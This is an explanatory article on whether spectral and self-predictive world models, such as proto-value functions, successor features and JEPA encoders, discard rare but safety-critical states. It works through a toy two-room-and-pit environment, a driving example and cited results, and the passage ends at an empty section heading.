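# Do spectral and self-predictive world models discard rare but safety-critical states?

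## What is a spectral world-model representation, and in what sense can a hazard be rare?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. A robot or a driving system can use one to compare courses of action before taking any of them. Many world models first compress each observation, such as a camera image, into a short vector of numbers called the latent, and then predict the next latent from the present one. Under idealised assumptions, several widely used ways of learning the latent keep the patterns in the environment that fade most slowly and drop the rest. Mathematicians call these patterns eigenvectors or singular vectors, and a state description made up of them is a spectral representation. The safety concern is that the dropped part might include hazards, which are states that bring serious and often irreversible harm, such as a crash, a fall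 or a pedestrian in the road.

### Two rooms and a pit

This section uses the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, as given in *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). A state is the agent's complete situation at one moment. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. For any one policy, the environment reduces to a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each next state. Each state also has a reward, which is negative if the state is undesirable. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, and the value of a state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards from that state onwards.

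A common example is a building with two rooms joined by a door. *Learning To Plan Using Harmonic Analysis Of Diffusion Models* (Mahadevan, Osentoski and colleagues, 2007) uses a version with 100 states, but three are enough to show the idea: the left room, the right room, and a pit in the floor of the right room. Suppose the agent moves at random with these probabilities at each step.

| From | to left room | to right room | to pit |
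|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Right room | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| Pit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Over a long run, the agent spends just under half its time in each room and 0.1 per cent of it in the pit. These shares are the visitation distribution. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted version, in which early visits count for more. The pit is rare in the plain sense that its share is small.

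We can assign a number to each state. Multiplying by the transition matrix replaces each number with the average number the agent will find one step later. This changes the shape of most patterns of numbers, but a few, called eigenvectors, are only scaled by a constant factor, the eigenvalue λ. This small building has three eigenvectors.

| Pattern | left room | right room | pit | λ | time scale |
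|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never fades |
| Rooms | 1 | −1.00 | −1.04 | 0.98 | 50 steps |
| Pit | 0.00 | −0.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 steps |

In the rooms pattern, an agent in the left room starts with a value of 1. Its expected value is 0.98 after one step, 0.36 after 50 steps and 0.02 after 200, because each step multiplies the expected value by λ. By 200 steps, it hardly matters where the agent began. The time scale in the last column is −1/ln λ. *Transition manifolds of complex metastable systems* (2017), a paper on systems that stay in a few configurations for long periods and seldom switch between them, uses the same conversion. Mahadevan and colleagues found a pattern of the same shape in their 100-state building, negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other.

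Truncation means keeping the k patterns with the largest eigenvalues and describing each state only by its entries in those patterns. With k = 2, the left room becomes (1, 1), the right room (1, −1.00) and the pit (1, −1.04), so the pit is almost identical to the room around it. A sufficiently sharp nonlinear readout could still detect the gap of 0.04 if noise did not swamp it. A linear readout could not single out the pit, because assigning 0 to the right room and −100 to the pit would require a weight of about 2,400 on the rooms pattern, which would assign about +4,800 to the left room.

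Keeping every pattern is impractical for anything larger than a toy problem, because there are as many patterns as states. There is also a decent argument for keeping the slow ones. Mahadevan and colleagues write the value function as a sum over eigenvectors, each weighted by α/(1 − γλ), where α measures how much of that pattern the reward contains. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γλ) is 100 for the constant pattern, 34 for the rooms and 2 for the pit. Since the reward may be unknown when the representation is learned, they suggest choosing patterns by this factor alone.

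The worry about hazards arises because the pit's penalty enters through α, and the rule does not depend on α. A pit with a penalty of 100 is therefore treated the same as one with a penalty of a million.

(One technicality. The agent in this example can undo every move, which guarantees real eigenvalues. One-way moves, such as a fall with no way back up, can produce complex ones. Proto-value functions, an early spectral method, get round this with a symmetrised matrix, and Gao and colleagues with singular vectors.)

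### From a table to an encoder

Nobody can write down the transition matrix for a camera feed, so modern systems learn the short vector with neural networks. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a useful example because its model has few parts. An encoder turns each video frame into a latent of 192 numbers, and a predictor uses that latent and the agent's action to predict the next latent. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder produces from the next frame. This is self-predictive learning, and systems that predict latents this way, without reconstructing the pixels, are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

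This connects to the two-room example because slow patterns are easy to predict. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) expresses this as a correlation between a pattern's value now and its value at the next step, which is higher for patterns with larger eigenvalues. In the idealised case that *R2R2* (2026) describes, the best self-predictive latent with k numbers spans exactly the top k eigenvectors.

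Self-prediction alone, though, has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every frame the same latent, making the next latent perfectly predictable. This failure is called collapse. In the two-room building, it corresponds to keeping only the constant pattern, the one with eigenvalue 1. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the latents vary but only within a few of the dimensions.

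*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of complete collapse. They removed the anti-collapse term from LeWorldModel and trained it on four control tasks. Prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. The planner's success rate fell from 92 to 2 per cent on one task, and from 88 to 40, 55.6 to 18 and 74 to 48 per cent on the others. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable, but success fell on every task.

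The term they removed is SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), which Balestriero and LeCun introduced. It pushes the latents in a training batch towards a standard Gaussian, which is spread equally in every direction. Checking this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latents onto many random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and compares the distribution along each line with a bell curve. If the projections onto every possible line match, the Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees that the full distribution does too.

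The guarantee is weaker in practice. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 latents that filled only 48 of 64 dimensions. All of these batches passed the test, as did 90 per cent of batches that filled only 32. Larger batches helped the test detect the unfilled dimensions, but adding more random lines did not. Their experiments concern image encoders, not world models, but the penalty is the same.

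SIGReg has a more basic limitation for rare states, because it constrains the shape of the latent distribution but not what the dimensions represent. A state with the pit's 0.1 per cent share appears in fewer than one in four random batches of 256 frames, and then usually as a single point. An encoder could place that point in the middle of the right room's latents while barely increasing the SIGReg penalty.

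Even a latent that shows no collapse has to leave information out. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) explain in *Predictive Closure* that matching a fixed distribution also fixes the latent's entropy, roughly the amount of information it carries, and an observation may contain more. Unlike a model trained to reconstruct its input, a JEPA is under no pressure to keep the details needed to reproduce it. Its training favours features whose present values together give the most information about their own next values, regardless of how harmful an outcome would be. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, says any world model's state must preserve some information and discard the rest. This becomes a safety problem when the discarded information includes a hazard such as a pit.

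### Two meanings of "frequency"

In spectral methods, "frequency" refers to how quickly a function varies across states, which is unrelated to how frequently a hazard occurs. The fact that these methods keep low frequencies and drop high ones therefore doesn't by itself imply that they discard rare hazards.

"Frequency" has two meanings here. Frequency of occurrence is the share of visits that a state receives, while spectral frequency measures how sharply a function over states changes between states one step apart. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) measures this sharpness with graph total variation. For a function f, this is the square root of half the sum, over all pairs of states, of (f(i) − f(j))² times the probability of stepping from i to j. Functions that vary gently along the paths the agent can take score low. Keeping only the first k eigenvectors keeps the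 gentlest components, so the representation cannot express a reward with a lot of sharp structure.

On a floor of alternating black and white tiles, a function that is +1 on black and −1 on white changes sign with each step to a neighbouring tile, so it has the highest possible spectral frequency, even if the agent visits all the tiles equally often. If an annex lies behind a door that is nearly always locked, a function that is 1 inside the annex and 0 elsewhere has a low spectral frequency because it changes only at the door, even though the agent may visit the annex very rarely.

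When moves are reversible, slowness in time and smoothness over states are the same thing, because a function that barely differs between neighbouring states barely changes as the agent moves. The pit's cost function is sharp because an agent that falls in usually gets out within a step or two, and the pit's 0.1 per cent share has almost no effect on this sharpness.

### Four properties of a hazard

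People call a hazard rare for several different reasons, and whether a spectral or self-predictive model discards it depends on which of them apply.

A hazard is rare in the literal sense when the agent seldom encounters it. This kind of rarity is a property of the visitation distribution, and its most direct effect is to limit the training data about the hazard. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the large environments of modern reinforcement learning, an agent meets many states once or never. No encoder can learn much about a state from one example, whatever its training objective.

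A hazard may also last only briefly. Its persistence, the probability that the agent is still in the hazard one step later, can change while the share of time the agent spends there stays the same. Suppose that at each step the agent is 500 times less likely to fall into the pit but also 500 times less likely to climb out, with a one in a thousand chance of escape. It still spends 0.1 per cent of its time in the pit, but persistence has risen from 0.5 to 0.999. The eigenvalue of the pit pattern has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.999, and now exceeds the rooms pattern's 0.98. Truncation to two patterns therefore keeps the pit and merges the two rooms. *Transition manifolds of complex metastable systems* uses "rare events" to mean the slow processes behind the largest eigenvalues, which is nearly the opposite of what "rare" means in the title question.

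Whether a state counts as brief depends on the length of a time step. *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026) describes simulated particles that gather first into four clusters and then into fewer. In one example, the four-cluster stage was so short compared with the 20 time units between snapshots that it played no part in the analysis. Similarly, a model that samples once a second could miss a stumble that lasts a fifth of a second.

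Being hard to predict is also different from being rare. A traffic light that changes at random is common but unpredictable, while a fall into a marked hole may happen once a year and still be perfectly predictable one step ahead from the agent's position and chosen action. Self-predictive training penalises unpredictability, because a feature whose next value can't be predicted adds error every time it changes. Levy and colleagues argue that, despite this penalty, a latent can retain the light if its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off.

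Lastly, a hazard may take up few pixels or account for little of the variance in the observations. The transition matrix does not record this property, since a pit is one state whether it fills the camera's view or a corner of it. Size matters only when an encoder works from images, and how much it matters depends on the training loss. *Small Features Matter* argues that in models trained to reconstruct their input, pixel error can favour large irrelevant scenery over a small detail that the task depends on. A loss on predicted latents does not weight features by pixel count in that way, so the encoder can keep a small feature if it is steady and predictable.

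Real hazards combine these properties differently. A child running out from between parked cars is a rare sight, is off the road within seconds, is hard to predict, and covers only a few dozen pixels at a distance. A legged robot lying on its back is also in a rare state, but it stays there until somebody picks it up, its next state is easy to predict, and its whole camera image is upside down. Truncation is much more likely to remove the child from a model's representation than the fall.

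## What do proto-value functions, successor features and self-predictive models keep?

Whether a model keeps a hazard such as the pit depends on which matrix its training method decomposes into patterns and how much weight each state has in that matrix. Spectral methods differ on both points.

### Proto-value functions

Proto-value functions start from a graph with one node per state and an edge between any two states that are one action apart. The adjacency matrix A records the edges, the diagonal matrix D records how many edges each state has, and the graph Laplacian is L = D − A. For any function f over the states, fᵀLf equals the sum of (f(i) − f(j))² over the edges. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues therefore change least between neighbours, and the method keeps the first k. Farebrother and colleagues describe each eigenvector as a time scale of a random walk's diffusion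 over the states.

*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes value functions as the result of rewards diffusing through the state space, so they tend to be smooth too. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) calls proto-value functions task-independent because they depend only on how the states connect.

An unweighted graph also leaves out how often the agent uses each connection. The two-room building becomes a chain of three nodes (left room, right room, pit), and its Laplacian has the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The first two patterns now separate the pit from the right room as clearly as they separate the two rooms, because the graph gives rare falls the same weight as moves between rooms.

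This doesn't hold in a larger building. Suppose the right room has many cells and the pit connects to just one of them, the edge cell. At the pit, the eigenvector equation is f(pit) − f(edge cell) = μf(pit), where μ is the Laplacian eigenvalue, so f(pit) = f(edge cell)/(1 − μ). For a smooth eigenvector with μ = 0.01, the pit's value differs from the edge cell's by about 1 per cent.

*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) derives proto-value functions another way. For each state, it considers the value function of a randomly moving agent that receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Up to a constant, proto-value functions are the k features that best fit all these value functions at once, in squared error with every state weighted equally. The pit's value function is included, but it has little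 influence on the fit. In the two-room building with γ = 0.99, it makes up about 0.03 per cent of the total squared size of the three value functions, because a randomly moving agent spends so little of its future in the pit.

The full state graph can't be built when the states are camera images, so *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) trains a neural network on sampled transitions instead. The network's outputs f₁ to f_k minimise half the expected value of Σᵢ(fᵢ(u) − fᵢ(v))², where u is a visited state and v is the state that follows it. A penalty keeps the outputs uncorrelated and gives each a mean square of 1 over the agent's visits. Without the penalty, the network could minimise this objective by outputting zero everywhere.

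Here states count in proportion to their visits, but the pit is penalised for how quickly the agent gets out rather than for how rarely it falls in. With 0.1 per cent of the visits, a function that is zero outside the pit has to reach about 32 inside it to have a mean square of 1. The squared jump is then about 1,000 whenever the agent enters or leaves, which happens about once in 1,000 steps. The penalty is half the product of the squared jump and its frequency, or 0.5. If falls were ten times rarer, the squared jump would be ten times larger and the penalty would still be 0.5. The rooms pattern has a penalty of only 0.02, so it takes the place instead.

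The network's objective also treats every connection as two-way, because Wu and colleagues define the affinity between two states as the average of the transition densities in both directions. The top of a cliff and the ground below it therefore have the same affinity in either direction, even if the agent can fall but never climb back. Averaging loses information about irreversibility, which is often what makes a state hazardous.

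*Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) recovers the individual eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. Any rotation of the k eigenvectors minimises the earlier objective equally well, so each network output need not match a single eigenvector, and the objective doesn't provide the eigenvalues. The new version constrains each output only against the ones before it and adds multipliers that converge to values proportional to the eigenvalues. The k outputs still span the same space, so a hazard missing from the earlier representation is missing from this one too. But the last eigenvalue gives the shortest time scale the representation keeps, which a designer could compare with how long a stumble or a skid lasts.

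### The successor representation and successor features

The successor representation is a table M whose entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ starting from s. Summing over time steps gives M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P is the transition matrix. If x is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, then Pᵗx = λᵗx, so the sum gives Mx = x/(1 − γλ). M therefore has the same eigenvectors as P, and the factors of 100, 34 and 2 from the two-room example are eigenvalues of M.

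Proto-value functions are the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) prove that, for a uniformly random policy, these are also the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, up to a scaling by D^½. They prefer to work from M because it handles random and one-way transitions, and because noise affects estimates of large eigenvalues less than estimates of small ones.

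Discounting never changes the order of real eigenvalues, but it changes the gaps between them. The rooms pattern's eigenvalue is about twice the pit's in P, but 17 times the pit's in M with γ = 0.99. The further ahead an agent plans, the stronger the case for dropping the pit when its representation has too few dimensions to keep every pattern.

The full table M loses nothing. In the two-room building, the expected discounted visits to the pit are 0.065 from the left room, 0.131 from the right room and 2.108 from the pit itself. Keeping only the top two patterns changes these to 0.065, 0.135 and 0.136. The forecasts from the two rooms are still about right, but the forecast from the pit is about 15 times too low and nearly the same as the forecast from the right room, so it no longer shows that the agent has fallen in.

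Successor features avoid truncation, but somebody has to choose the features. Given features φᵢ(s), the successor feature ψᵢ(s) is the expected discounted sum of φᵢ from s onwards. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, its value function is the sum of the successor features with the same weights.

Suppose a designer for the two-room building supplies one feature for the left room and another for everything on the right, including the pit. The successor features will then forecast time spent on each side perfectly, but they won't forecast falls separately. Adding a third feature that is 1 in the pit produces the column 0.065, 0.131, 2.108, however rare the pit is. Rarity affects only how much experience the agent needs before the forecast is accurate. But a designer can add this feature only for a hazard that somebody has thought of and that a sensor or an encoder can detect.

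Successor features built on learned features can still discard rare but safety-critical states. Machado and colleagues took their features from a network trained to reconstruct Atari game screens, so any object missing from the network's latent representation was also missing from the successor features.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, wanted an agent that could pursue any reward without anyone choosing features beforehand. They learn two vectors of length d. The forward vector F describes where a state and action lead under a given policy, and the backward vector B describes how to reach a state and action. Training fits FᵀB to the successor measure (the continuous version of M) divided by ρ, the share of each state-action pair in the training data. This gives a rank-d approximation in which a whole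 family of policies shares one B.

Once the reward is specified, the agent averages reward × B over the training data to get a vector z, then picks the action with the largest Fᵀz. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that this treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They also expect a bias towards long-range behaviour, because a rank-d approximation favours the large eigenvalues of P.

The two-room building shows how this could affect a penalty. If the right room has a reward of 1 and the pit a penalty of 100, then, weighted by their shares of the data, they contribute about 0.5 × B(right room) and −0.1 × B(pit) to z. If d is so small that the two B vectors are nearly equal, the sum is about 0.4 × B(right room). The penalty then slightly lowers the value the agent assigns to the right room as a whole, without marking the pit as a place to avoid.

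The experiments show mild blurring of this kind. In a four-room maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and its value map was visibly more blurred than with d = 75. Stopping one cell away from the intended position is harmless near a goal but would be dangerous near a drop.

Touati and Ollivier also added forbidden states after training, by subtracting multiples of those states' B vectors from the goal's B vector. The trajectories they show avoid these states in every domain they tried. But someone had listed the forbidden positions, and the evidence is a set of example paths rather than a failure rate.

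Their Ms. Pacman agent shows how a model can retain a hazard that nobody listed. They trained B only on the player's position, so it does not encode the monsters. But F takes the whole screen as input, and capture by a monster ends the game, which prevents all future visits to any position. F must therefore encode the monsters to predict those visits. A hazard that cuts off the agent's future changes the whole successor measure, so it is much more likely to survive compression than the pit, which the agent soon climbs out of.

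### Self-predictive learning

The methods so far are designed to factorise a matrix. Self-predictive training only teaches a model to predict the next latent, but *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why it ends up doing something similar.

Their model is small enough to analyse completely. It has n states, and row s of an n × k matrix Φ is the latent of state s. A k × k matrix W predicts the next latent from the present one. The loss is the mean squared prediction error, with present states drawn uniformly. Training avoids collapse because W is always the best predictor for the current Φ and because the gradient doesn't flow through the target, so the encoder cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

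Under these rules, Tang and colleagues prove that ΦᵀΦ never changes during training. If the k columns of Φ start out orthonormal, they stay orthonormal, and training can only rotate them within the space of functions over states. The best predictor is then W = ΦᵀPΦ. For a symmetric P, substituting this W into the loss gives (k − f)/n, where f is the trace of WᵀW, so lower prediction error means larger f.

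If the columns of Φ are eigenvectors of P, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value give the largest possible f. The orthogonality constraint stops the encoder from filling all k columns with copies of the top eigenvector.

Unlike the earlier methods, self-predictive encoders select patterns by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. On the chequered floor from the previous section, the black-and-white pattern changes sign at every step, so its eigenvalue is −1. Proto-value functions drop this pattern first because it is the sharpest, and the successor representation gives it a factor of only about 0.5. A self-predictive encoder would keep it, because a pattern that always flips is perfectly predictable. The encoder could keep a wobble that reverses at every time step for the same reason.

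The theorem applies only when P is symmetric. In a connected world with symmetric transition probabilities, the agent visits every state equally often in the long run, so no state is rare. The theorem therefore does not cover the two-room building, where the agent enters the pit with probability 0.001 and leaves it with probability 0.5. For reversible moves like these, the algebra of the loss still works if we weight states by how often the agent visits them and make the latents orthonormal under that weighting, but the proof about training does not automatically carry over.

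Even when P is symmetric, training may not reach the top eigenvectors. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which an encoder that starts near the wrong eigenvector gets stuck at a point that is not an eigenvector. In 100 randomly generated environments without symmetry, f usually rose well above its starting value, though not always steadily or to its maximum. It hardly rose in a three-state environment they built, but training a second encoder to predict backwards in time solved that case. The pair of encoders tends towards the leading singular vectors of P if the reversed process also has a valid transition matrix, which is a weaker condition than symmetry.

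Practical systems often predict several steps ahead. In this model, predicting n steps ahead replaces P with Pⁿ and each eigenvalue λ with λⁿ. At five steps, the rooms pattern still has an eigenvalue of 0.90, while the pit's falls from 0.50 to 0.03. Conditioning on actions may help the representation keep the pit, because a fall that is unlikely under the average policy may be nearly certain under the action that causes it. Tang and colleagues extend the analysis to this case by giving each action its own encoder and transition matrix.

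One of the latent's k dimensions is taken up by the constant pattern, which carries no information about the state. Several penalties against collapse first subtract the batch average from the latents, and *R2R2* proves that this removes the constant pattern. The paper proposes a penalty that skips the subtraction, arguing that the constant carries information about the global dynamics. The direct evidence is one simulated task, a trotting dog, on which the version with the subtraction did worse. Losing the constant doesn't make hazards harder to find, since it has the same value in the pit as in the room.

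Another result in *R2R2* is more relevant to hazards. Agents that learn from little data often reuse it heavily, with 20 training updates for each environment step. On a task of standing a simulated humanoid upright, this reuse drove the smallest singular values of an existing agent's latents almost to zero. The new penalty kept them well above zero, and it raised the agent's normalised score over 11 control tasks from 1.02 to 1.24. These experiments didn't test hazards, but they suggest that training can remove more fine detail than the chosen k requires. A second design in *R2R2* passes the original state directly to the controller alongside the latent, in case the encoder loses high-frequency details.

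### JEPA world models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, extend the spectral reading to models that plan. For each action a, they build a co-occurrence matrix of the probabilities of seeing observation x now and x⁺ next when the agent takes a. They divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two observations' marginal probabilities.

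Their loss is the usual squared prediction error plus a term that discourages the predicted latent from resembling the latents of unrelated observations. When all latents have unit length, the squared error equals 2 minus twice the dot product of prediction and target. Completing the square turns the whole loss into the squared distance between the normalised co-occurrence matrix and a product of two matrices of rank k, plus a constant. The best such product keeps the k largest singular values, and the remaining loss is the sum of the squares of the rest. (Strictly, this is a lower bound, because the best product may require latents of unequal length.)

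How much a rare state counts depends on the normalisation. In the two-room building, treated as having a single action, the probability that the agent is in the pit at two successive steps is 0.0005. Dividing by the pit's share of 0.001 gives its persistence, 0.5, compared with 0.989 for staying in the right room.

This theory does not exactly describe LeWorldModel or most other JEPAs, which prevent collapse by other means, such as SIGReg or blocking the gradient. But unlike the earlier results, it bounds how badly a planner can do. Cui and colleagues define regret as the probability of reaching the goal under the best action minus the probability under the planner's choice. For one-step plans, the expected regret is at most 2c√R. Here R is the squared distance between the matrix and its approximation, for the action for which that distance is largest, and c is the average of √(goal's share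 ÷ start's share), computed for the action that makes the goal most common.

The constant c makes the bound weak for rare, safety-critical states. From a common state to an equally common goal, the square root is 1, but from the pit to the right room it is about 22. Regret is a difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and any bound above 1 is uninformative. For plans of T steps, the bound grows in proportion to T and uses the largest ratio instead of the average, so a single rare starting state can make it useless everywhere. Regret also depends only on whether the agent reaches its goal, so falling into the pit adds no more regret than stopping one step short.

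Enlarging the latent is also only a partial remedy, because a larger k leaves out fewer singular values but increases the part of the bound that comes from limited data. Cui and colleagues therefore tried adding information from an earlier layer of the encoder. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, they compared the last layer joined to an earlier one with the last layer alone and with two joined copies of the last layer.

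| Latent | Success at horizon 25 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 64.0% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Layer 12, twice | 68.0% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Layers 3 and 12 | 77.3% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| Layers 6 and 12 | 74.7% | 33.3% | 14.0% |
| Layers 9 and 12 | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.0% |

Adding layer 3 or 6 helped considerably at the shortest horizon, while using two copies of layer 12 did little. The earlier layers evidently held useful information that the planner could not get from the last layer. PushT has no hazards, so we don't know whether adding earlier layers would also recover a pedestrian missing from the last one.

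### What depth changes

The results above describe either the best solution or a single-layer encoder. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) solved the training dynamics of deep linear encoders and found that the ranking of features depends much more on their regression coefficients, ρ, than on their variance. A feature's ρ is the covariance between its present and next values, divided by the variance of its present value. For a stationary process, ρ is the feature's correlation with itself one step later, which makes it the counterpart of λ.

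In an encoder with L layers, a feature has a weight of ρ^L under a JEPA loss and ρ^(L/(L+1)) under a loss that reconstructs the input. With five layers, a feature with ρ = 0.98 gets a weight of 0.90 under the JEPA loss and 0.98 under reconstruction, while a feature with ρ = 0.5 gets 0.03 and 0.56. Adding layers to a JEPA therefore greatly reduces the weight of features that are hard to predict, including those of a brief hazard.

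A hazard that is small in the image does better, because in their model of video ρ depends on how strong a feature is relative to its own noise. A faint but clean signal can have a higher ρ than large, flickering foliage, in which case a JEPA will eventually give the signal more weight.

The time needed to learn a feature is roughly inversely proportional to its covariance. A feature that is active in 0.1 per cent of frames has a covariance within a small factor of a thousandth of that of a feature active half the time, though its ρ can be just as high. In this analysis, rarity barely affects the final weight but can delay learning so much that training stops first. Littwin and colleagues assume linear networks and features that do not interact, and they warn that realistic data will depart from these assumptions. Simulations with ordinary random starting weights showed the same qualitative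 pattern.

| Method | Matrix it factorises | How states count | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-value functions | Graph Laplacian, D − A | Equally, regardless of visits | Functions that change sharply between neighbours |
| Neural Laplacian (Wu and colleagues) | I minus a two-way average of P | By share of visits | Fast patterns, and the direction of one-way moves |
| Truncated successor representation | (I − γP)⁻¹ | Equally, once the table is accurate | Patterns with small or negative λ |
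| Successor features | None | Each state has its own forecast | Anything missing from the chosen features |
| Forward-backward | Successor measure divided by data share | By share of the training data | Rewards uncorrelated with B, and local detail |
| Self-predictive (Tang and colleagues) | P, assumed symmetric | Equally | Patterns whose λ is close to zero |
| JEPA theory (Cui and colleagues) | Normalised co-occurrence matrix for each action | By share, which the normalisation largely cancels | Patterns with small singular values |
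| Deep linear JEPA (Littwin and colleagues) | None explicitly; training acts on input covariances | By share of the training data | Features with low ρ, and slow learners if training is short |

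## Does being rare push a state out of the leading eigenvectors?

Rarity alone does not push a state out of the leading eigenvectors. In a reversible environment, a hazard's place among them depends on how long the agent stays in it, and hardly at all on its share of the visits. Wu and colleagues' objective was an earlier example, since the pit's penalty stayed at 0.5 no matter how rarely the agent fell in.

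### Persistence and the Rayleigh quotient

An environment is reversible if, over a long run, the agent steps from x to y as often as from y to x. *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets* (Chen, Sidky and Ferguson, 2019) gives the standard results that such systems have real eigenvalues and that their eigenvectors are orthogonal when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it.

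The Rayleigh quotient of a function u over the states is the average of u(now) × u(next step), divided by the average of u². If u averages zero over visits, this quotient is a weighted average of the eigenvalues other than the constant eigenvector's, where each weight is the share of u's variance along the corresponding eigenvector. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one of these eigenvalues is at least as large as the quotient.

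What follows is a derivation from these facts and not a theorem in Chen and colleagues' paper. Let A be a set of states with a share ε of the visits, and let s be its persistence, the chance of still being in A one step later. The indicator of A is 1 inside A and 0 elsewhere. To normalise it, subtract its mean, ε, and divide by its standard deviation, √(ε(1 − ε)). The agent is in A at two successive steps with probability εs, so the Rayleigh quotient is

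(εs − ε²) / (ε − ε²) = (s − ε) / (1 − ε).

A rare set contributes little to the average product in the numerator and equally little to the variance in the denominator, so one factor of ε cancels.

| Share of visits, ε | Persistence, s | Average length of a visit | Rayleigh quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.990 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.990 |
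| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.499 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.05 steps | 0.049 |

For a fixed persistence, making a set rarer raises the quotient slightly. In the two-room building, the formula gives 0.98 for the left room and 0.50 for the pit, which match the eigenvalues of the rooms pattern and the pit pattern.

For a hazard with ε = 0.001 and s = 0.99, the environment must have a non-constant eigenvector with an eigenvalue of at least 0.990. At least 90 per cent of the indicator's variance must also lie in slow eigenvectors, those with eigenvalues of 0.9 or more, because otherwise the weighted average of the eigenvalues could not reach 0.99.

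With s = 0.05, the quotient is 0.049. If the environment has no negative eigenvalues, at most about 5 per cent (0.049/0.9) of this indicator can lie in eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.9 or more. Negative eigenvalues would raise that limit to about 55 per cent, because they could offset large positive ones in the average. The chequered floor has a negative eigenvalue, but a reversible process that runs in continuous time and is sampled at intervals has none. Chen and colleagues add that negative eigenvalues rarely appear in well-trained models with enough data at a fine enough time resolution.

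A persistent hazard can still be left out of the leading eigenvectors if enough other patterns decay more slowly. Suppose a building has 200 rooms, each with a persistence of 0.999. By the same kind of argument, there are at least 200 eigenvalues of 2 × 0.999 − 1 = 0.998 or more. That is more patterns than LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions could hold, so a hazard with s = 0.99 might get no dimension of its own. A common state with the same persistence could be left out for the same reason.

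### Crashes that end the drive, and crashes that reset it

Suppose that at each step a car has a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing and a 0.9 per cent chance of reaching its destination, and otherwise drives on. Suppose also that both endings are absorbing, meaning that the car never leaves them.

Let h be the probability that the drive ends in a crash. It is 1 in the crash, 0 at the destination and 0.1 on the road. From the road, the expected value of h one step later is 0.001 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1, the same as its current value. So h is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, as slow as the constant pattern, even though the environment is not reversible.

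Chemists call a function like h a committor. *Optimal Reaction Coordinates* (Bittracher, Mollenhauer and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the probability of reaching one chosen state before another, and notes its mathematical relation to the leading eigenvectors. For safety, h is more useful than a crash detector because it would rise before anything had gone wrong, for example on an icy stretch of road.

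(If the car has no destination and every drive eventually ends in a crash, h is 1 everywhere and carries no information. The slowest remaining pattern then separates cars that have crashed from cars that have not. With a 0.1 per cent risk per step, its eigenvalue is 0.999.)

Now suppose a simulator puts the car back on the road one step after it crashes or arrives. The expected value of h one step after a crash is now 0.1 instead of 1, so h is no longer an eigenvector. The eigenvector that separates crashes from arrivals is now 9 in the crash, −1 at the destination and 0 on the road, and its eigenvalue is 0. The crash is as likely and as severe as before, but the eigenvector that identifies it has moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

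Recording for longer after the crash raises the eigenvalue. If the simulator leaves the wreck or the parked car in view for 100 steps on average before resetting, the same pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.99. A few seconds of footage after each accident can raise the pattern's rank more than a larger number of accidents would.

Some training pipelines instead discard the pair of frames that spans a reset. The crash frame then appears in training only as a prediction target. Whether training pushes the encoder to represent it depends on what preceded the crash.

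### Brief hazards with a precursor

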